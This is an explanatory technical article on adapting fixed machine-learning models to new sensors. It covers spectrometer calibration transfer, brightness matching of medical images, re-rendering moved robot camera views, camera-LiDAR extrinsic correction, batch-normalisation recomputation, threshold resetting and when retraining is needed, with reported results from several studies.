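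With a wider lens, with a focal length of 800 pixels, the software has to enlarge the image and crop it. This makes the car 30 pixels high again, but those 30 rows are interpolated from only 24 in the original image, and cropping removes a fifth of the view's width.

### Learning a conversion from paired samples

Chemists have dealt with this problem for decades. A near-infrared spectrometer measures how strongly a sample absorbs light at many wavelengths, and a fixed formula converts the readings into, say, the moisture content of grain. The same formula can give wrong results on a second spectrometer, because the two respond slightly differently. The remedy is *calibration transfer*, which the magazine Spectroscopy describes in four steps:

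1. Measure a varied set of samples on the old instrument.
2. Measure the same samples on the new one.
3. Calculate coefficients that estimate the old readings from the new ones.
4. Use these coefficients to convert every later reading before it reaches the formula.

The number of samples limits how flexible the conversion can be. Spectroscopy's *Calibration Transfer, Part III* gives 10 to 40 or more samples per measured substance as the traditional range. If a spectrum has 500 wavelengths and the conversion calculates each old reading from all 500 new ones, 20 samples can't determine the coefficients.

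A patent filed in 1991 by Kowalski, Veltkamp and Wang, *Calibration transfer for analytical instruments*, contains a "piecewise" solution, in which each old reading depends on several new readings but not on all of them. In practice these are its neighbours. With a window of five wavelengths, 20 samples have to determine only five coefficients at a time. If the new instrument's scale is off by half a step, for example, the fit may give

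old reading at i ≈ 0.5 × (new reading at i) + 0.5 × (new reading at i + 1)

Wang and Kowalski (1992), in *Calibration Transfer and Measurement Stability of Near-Infrared Spectrometers*, applied this method, piecewise direct standardisation, to gasoline samples from two spectrometers. Dreassi, Ceramelli and colleagues, in *Transfer of calibration in near-infrared reflectance spectrometry*, compared four other conversions, including a correction of slope and intercept. They reported substantially smaller errors after standardisation on both laboratory and industrial samples. *Standardization methods for handling instrument related signal shift* applies standardisation to gas-sensor arrays, using either a separate straight-line fit for each sensor or one conversion for the whole array.

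The conversion can't supply detail that the new instrument doesn't measure. If the new instrument's resolution is too coarse to separate two narrow peaks, no coefficients can reliably separate them. Spectroscopy therefore lists resolution among the properties that must nearly match, along with wavelength scale, linearity and several others. When two instruments are of different types, Pharma Manufacturing's *NIR Calibration Transfer* favors converting in the opposite direction, making the old training spectra look like the new ones and then rebuilding the formula. That is retraining, so it isn't an option when the model must stay fixed.

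*One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) applies the same approach to the features that a foundation model computes from a slide. A small classifier takes these features as input, so this is still a correction at the classifier's input. The method uses tissue scanned on two devices to predict how features shift between the devices. The correction brought paired features 16% to 39% closer together. It worked better with control images from the same slide than with unrelated ones from the same scanner, which suggests that the shift isn't one constant offset per scanner.

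Averages don't show how often such a correction makes a case worse. For one of the models, on scanners not used in the fitting, the learned correction and a simpler one gave similar average distances, but the learned one made 2.4% of cases worse and the simpler one 6.8%. Closer features are also only indirect evidence of better diagnoses.

### Matching brightness without paired samples

Often nobody has recorded the same cases with both sensors. The operator can then try to match the distribution of pixel values. If F_new(v) is the share of pixels at or below v in the new images, and F_old is the same for the old ones, the corrected value is

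v′ = F_old⁻¹(F_new(v))

If the 70th-percentile value is 120 in the new images and 150 in the old ones, the software replaces 120 with 150.

Matching new images to old ones assumes that both sets show similar things. If the old images came mostly from younger women, whose breasts tend to be denser and look brighter on a mammogram, matching makes the new patients' breasts look denser than they are. Matching each image separately is riskier because it gives every image the same brightness distribution, removing differences that a density model may need.

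*Learning to Harmonize Cross-vendor X-ray Images by Non-linear Image Dynamics Correction* (2025) tests a more flexible brightness correction, GDCE, on fixed classifiers. For breast density classification on one scanner, the AUC was 0.89 with GDCE, compared with 0.52 and 0.80 with two simpler ways of preparing the images. On another scanner, results improved for the two middle density classes but got worse for the lowest and highest, perhaps because GDCE makes unusual images look more like typical ones.

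After the correction, precision (the share of flagged cases that are correct) for pneumonia on X-rays from one brand of machine rose from 55.3% to 71.0%, but sensitivity fell from 97.0% to 73.3%. For every 100 patients with pneumonia, the classifier had found 97 and raised 78 false alarms. It now found 73 and raised 30. Both precision and sensitivity are now close to those for the other brand, so the classifier behaves more consistently across machines, but it is much worse for a hospital that uses it to rule out pneumonia. The F1 score barely changed, from 0.70 to 0.72, so much of the effect looks like that of a higher threshold rather than better recognition.

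### Re-rendering the view of a moved camera

If a camera only turns, software can warp its image back to the old view without knowing how far away anything is. If the camera also changes position, near objects shift more than distant ones, so the software needs the depth of every pixel. In *HOMEWARD*, Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026) show the effect of errors in that depth. They moved the camera of a simulated robot, corrected its images in several ways, and gave the corrected images to OpenVLA-OFT, a policy with fixed weights. The table covers 408 camera positions for one group of tasks.

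| Image given to the policy | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 79.7% |
| Warped as if the scene were flat, with the true camera positions | 70.8% |
| Re-rendered with the true depth and camera positions | 90.4% |
| Re-rendered with estimated depth and camera positions | 72.8% |
| The same, with the robot's moving parts drawn in (HOMEWARD) | 91.4% |

The realistic version of the correction, which used estimated depth, worked worse than no correction. The estimates were reasonable for the table and the objects on it but broke the thin, moving arm into scattered pieces. HOMEWARD avoids this by drawing the arm from its measured joint angles, which the robot knows exactly. But when Lyu and colleagues drew the whole robot, including a base that the table normally hides, the base covered part of the workspace and success fell to 39.0%.

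HOMEWARD needs one image from the old camera position, the old camera's calibration and a 3D model of the robot, but no calibration of the moved camera. Across all 1,599 camera positions in the benchmark, it raised OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 62.5% to 77.6% and pi-0.5's from 76.5% to 95.1%.

For the smallest group of camera shifts, however, it lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 93.5% to 87.4%. A safeguard leaves the image unchanged if the camera has turned by less than 0.5 degrees and has hardly changed in position or focal length, but even the benchmark's smallest shifts exceeded these limits, so it never took effect. A higher limit might have avoided the loss, but an operator would have to find it by testing. All these results come from simulation, and Lyu and colleagues note that a real robot's arm won't look exactly like the drawn one.

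### Estimating a new calibration automatically

Some driving systems try to correct for a shifted camera or LiDAR by estimating new extrinsics from ordinary driving data. Ma and Yan (2026) tested a classical version of this method in *Auditing Targetless Camera–LiDAR Extrinsic Correction before Recursive Use*. This version shifts the LiDAR points until jumps in distance line up with edges in the camera image.

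With mild artificial errors of 0.5 to 2 degrees, the correction increased the average rotation error from 1.25 to 6.24 degrees. Outdoor images contain many edges unrelated to distance, such as those from leaves, shadows and road texture, so a wrong position can fit better than the true one. The correction also moved away from the true calibration when it started there. An operator can easily run the same check on a vehicle with a known good calibration.

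For severe errors of 5 to 10 degrees, combining 20 frames reduced the rotation error by 2.52 degrees but increased the position error by 17.7 cm. Whether this is an improvement depends on distance. At 20 m, 2.52 degrees corresponds to 88 cm, so the change may be worthwhile, but at 1 m it corresponds to only 4.4 cm. Ma and Yan's combined score, which effectively measures the error at 1 m, got worse.

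They then used the corrections in a program that estimates the car's path from camera and LiDAR data, in which errors accumulate.

| Extrinsics in use | Average path error | Mismatch between predicted and observed image points |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 7.5 m | 1.97 pixels |
| Always corrected | 20.5 m | 1.94 pixels |
| True values | 4.5 m | 1.98 pixels |

Constant correction nearly tripled the path error but gave the smallest mismatch in the image, so an operator who judged it by how well the points fit would have approved it. Ma and Yan also looked for a rule that would accept only the good corrections. No rule they tried met their safety requirements on the calibration data, so the one they used in the final test accepted no corrections, and the path error was the same as without correction.

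Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) had more success with selective updates in *CalibSwitch*. One neural network estimates the extrinsics for every frame, and another selects either that estimate or the current values, based partly on image sharpness, LiDAR coverage and agreement with earlier estimates. The researchers simulated lasting changes in sensor position in two thirds of their nuScenes sequences and fed the results to a BEVFusion detector with fixed weights.

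| Policy | Estimates adopted | Adopted estimates that made the calibration worse | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first estimate | None | – | 62.4 |
| Update at every frame | 100% | 49.2% | 64.6 |
| CalibSwitch | 9.7% | 0.54% | 66.0 |

Updating at every frame worsened the calibration about 17,300 times, while CalibSwitch worsened it about 18 times. Frequent updates still beat no updates in this test because many sensors had moved. In a separate test with stable sensors and temporarily poor images, frequent updates gave a nuScenes detection score of 66.9, compared with 68.1 for keeping the first estimate and 69.3 for CalibSwitch.

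These results are consistent with the audit. The simulated changes in the table's test were as large as 15 degrees around each axis, 1 m along two axes and 0.75 m along the third. In a test with even larger changes, the estimates were off by 5.9 degrees and 25 cm on average. An estimate of that accuracy can help after a large change but not after a drift of 1 degree. Using it needlessly can also make detection worse: in Zhang and colleagues' own figures, the detector's mAP was 68.1 with the vehicle's nominal calibration and 66.1 with the estimated one. For the small knocks that a fleet operator is most likely to see, neither study gives good evidence that automatic correction helps, and recalibrating in a workshop is safer.

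### Correcting position and timing inside the model

Even with the correct calibration file, a network can depend on properties of its old sensors. *Beyond the Benchmark* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes Released-to-Real, a method that looks for these dependencies and corrects for them without changing any weights. The main example is a camera detector trained on nuScenes and run on a car whose five cameras sit about 0.2 m higher, have different lenses and record ten images a second. Three corrections raised the detector's vehicle mAP from 0.041 to 0.420, on a scale from 0 to 1.

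The first step uses software to re-render each input image as if it had been taken with a nuScenes camera and lens. This raised the mAP to 0.200.

Next, the researchers looked for patterns that depend on a pixel's position and not on what the image shows. They fed the network scrambled images and pure noise and averaged the features that came out. The average still contained a pattern organised by image row, which makes sense, because a row tells the network something about distance. On flat ground, a point at distance Z appears

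f × H / Z

pixels below the horizon, where H is the camera's height. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a height of 1.55 m, a point 20 m away appears 77.5 pixels below the horizon. From 1.75 m it appears 87.5 pixels below, and a network that relied only on the row would place it at 17.7 m. The correction subtracts the old row pattern from the features and adds a version stretched to fit the new height. In the five-camera test this raised the mAP only from 0.200 to 0.207. On a car with one camera it helped more, but the detector still placed nearby vehicles at 95% of their true distance, compared with 92% before.

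The last correction restores the original time between frames. The detector keeps a memory of recent frames, which were 0.5 seconds apart in nuScenes. At ten frames a second, the same number of frames covers a fifth as much time. Zhu and colleagues ran five copies of the memory, starting 0.1 seconds apart, so that each received a new frame every 0.5 seconds while the system still produced detections ten times a second. This raised the mAP from 0.207 to 0.420.

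In the table, how much each step helps depends on the detector and the car. The anchor-based detector uses the calibration file directly and started much higher.

| Corrections applied | Main detector, five cameras | Main detector, one camera | Anchor-based detector, one camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.041 | 0.014 | 0.392 |
| Camera view or reference frame | 0.200 | 0.211 | 0.430 |
| Also camera height | 0.207 | 0.243 | 0.467 |
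| Also time interval | 0.420 | 0.475 | 0.467 |

For the anchor-based detector, the first step only moved the reference point for its coordinates. Re-rendering the images made the detector perform worse, because the narrower nuScenes view left out part of what the new camera captured.

A LiDAR detector and tracker produced the reference labels for these tests, and an AI agent reviewed the results. If the LiDAR missed a distant car that the camera detector found, the test counted a false alarm. Every setting was scored against the same labels, so the gain from 0.041 to 0.420 is much too large to come from such errors, but the exact level of 0.420 is less certain. On public Waymo scenes, the same detector's mAP also rose, from 0.070 to 0.232, which is still low.

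Better detection led to a smaller improvement in driving. In simulated drives with a planner that uses the detected objects, the success rate rose from 71.4% to 79.9%. When the planner used the reference objects instead, the rate was 89.7%.

The method's corrections for one design don't fit another. It also requires access to the network's internals and the old cameras' calibration. The supplier of a third detector hadn't published that calibration, so the researchers had to choose the height correction by trial on one of their cars.

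### When "training-free" still changes the model

Another common correction inside a network recomputes its normalisation statistics. A batch normalisation layer converts each value v to

y = γ × (v − μ) / σ + β

Training sets the weights γ and β. The mean μ and standard deviation σ are running averages from the training data and are also stored in the model file. Suppose μ is 10 and σ is 2, and a new sensor raises every value by 3. A value of 10 becomes 13, and its normalised value rises from 0 to 1.5. If the operator recomputes μ from images from the new sensor, μ becomes 13 and the normalised value returns to 0.

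Recomputing the stored numbers changes the function that the model computes, although developers often call the method training-free because it needs no labels and leaves γ and β alone. An archived image from the old sensor, which used to give 0, now gives −1.5, so earlier validation results no longer apply to this model. The method also treats a change in patients the same way as a sensor change. If the values rose because more patients are ill, recomputing μ subtracts part of the disease signal.

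An operator should therefore treat recomputed statistics as a new model version, with a new checksum and its own validation, and a regulator may well do the same. If the software recomputes them for every batch, one patient's result can depend on which other patients' images are in the batch. Operators should treat Released-to-Real's internal corrections with similar caution, because adding a constant to a network's features changes its outputs, just as changing a weight does.

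### Resetting the threshold

The simplest correction at the output is a new decision threshold, as in Grampian. Without labels, the operator can choose the threshold by *quantile matching*. To keep an action rate of 13%, they run the unchanged model on recent cases from the new chain, sort the scores, and put the threshold at the 87th percentile. With 1,000 cases, that is between the 130th and 131st highest scores.

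Because of chance, the true action rate will usually be between 11% and 15% with 1,000 cases, and between 9% and 17% with 250. If the new chain gives many cases the same top score, there may be no threshold that produces 13%.

A more serious problem arises if disease has become more common. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 patients used to be ill, and the model flagged 130 patients, including 90 of the ill ones. Now 200 are ill. If the threshold still flags only 130 patients, the model misses 70 ill patients even if every flag is correct. Sensitivity falls from 90% to at most 65%, but the action rate stays at 13% and so doesn't reveal the drop.

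The action rate also looks normal if the ranking has got worse. If the new chain made the scores random, the model would still flag 130 of 1,000 people, but those flagged would include only about 13 of the 100 who are ill. The operator should check the ranking on cases with known answers before relying on the new threshold.

Roschewitz and colleagues extend quantile matching to the whole range of scores. Their method applies the brightness-matching formula to scores instead of pixels, so a corrected score of 0.30 falls at the same percentile as a score of 0.30 did on the old scanner. This preserves several thresholds at once, which helps if one program recalls patients above 0.30 and another prioritises those above 0.60.

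The method needs no labels, and about 250 examinations from the new scanner and 1,000 from the old one were enough. A mammography unit that screens 40 women a day would collect the 250 new examinations in just over six working days. Until then, someone has to handle the uncorrected scores.

The large improvement on the Giotto scanner was an exception. On the other two scanners, the correction restored the balance between sensitivity and specificity, but Youden's index fell slightly, from 0.599 to 0.594 on the Siemens and from 0.644 to 0.640 on the GE. One error rate went down and the other went up, without reducing their sum. The correction is still useful if a screening programme has approved a particular balance.

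In simulations, repeated correction also kept the balance stable while a new scanner gradually replaced an old one. Running the correction permanently is risky, though, because it would also hide a real rise in disease. It is safer to apply it once after a known equipment change and then hold it fixed.

### When only retraining or the old sensor will do

No correction can recover information that the new chain fails to record. If the new camera clips bright areas, the new LiDAR puts one row of points on a distant car instead of four, or a new mounting position hides the object, the operator needs to restore the old setup or use another sensor that records the missing information. Retraining can't recover that information either, though it may help the model make better use of what remains.

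In other cases the information is present, but the model can't use it in its new form and no simple conversion is good enough. For example, when the cameras changed for the driving policy that read another network's features, a linear conversion recovered less than half of its driving score. The realistic options are then to retrain the model or use the old sensor.

Sensor corrections also don't help when the meaning of the labels has changed. Castro and colleagues give the example of hospitals that use different grading scales. Nobody can derive a correction without knowing how the scales differ, and experts may have to relabel some cases.

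Retraining can be better even where correction works. Lyu and colleagues compared HOMEWARD with a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on more than 20,000 altered demonstrations. On long tasks, they also tested both with the camera moved further around the robot than it had been in that training.

| Policy | Camera positions similar to the retraining data | Camera moved around the robot, long tasks |
|---|---|---|
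| Original | 62.5% | 33.7% |
| Original with HOMEWARD | 77.6% | 61.7% |
| Retrained | 95.7% | 68.2% |
| Retrained with HOMEWARD | 91.1% | 83.3% |

The retrained policy outperforms the corrected original in both columns. Adding the correction to the retrained policy improves results for unfamiliar positions but worsens them for familiar ones, so an operator who retrains a model should test whether to keep its old corrections in the input chain.

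Retraining has its own risks. Zhu and colleagues also retrained a driving planner for their car. One version improved its score on recorded drives from 0.698 to 0.809, but when it controlled the simulated car, its success rate fell from 82.2% to 78.1% and its collision rate rose from 4.4% to 12.2%. Another version, trained with a different reward, reached a success rate of 95.2%.
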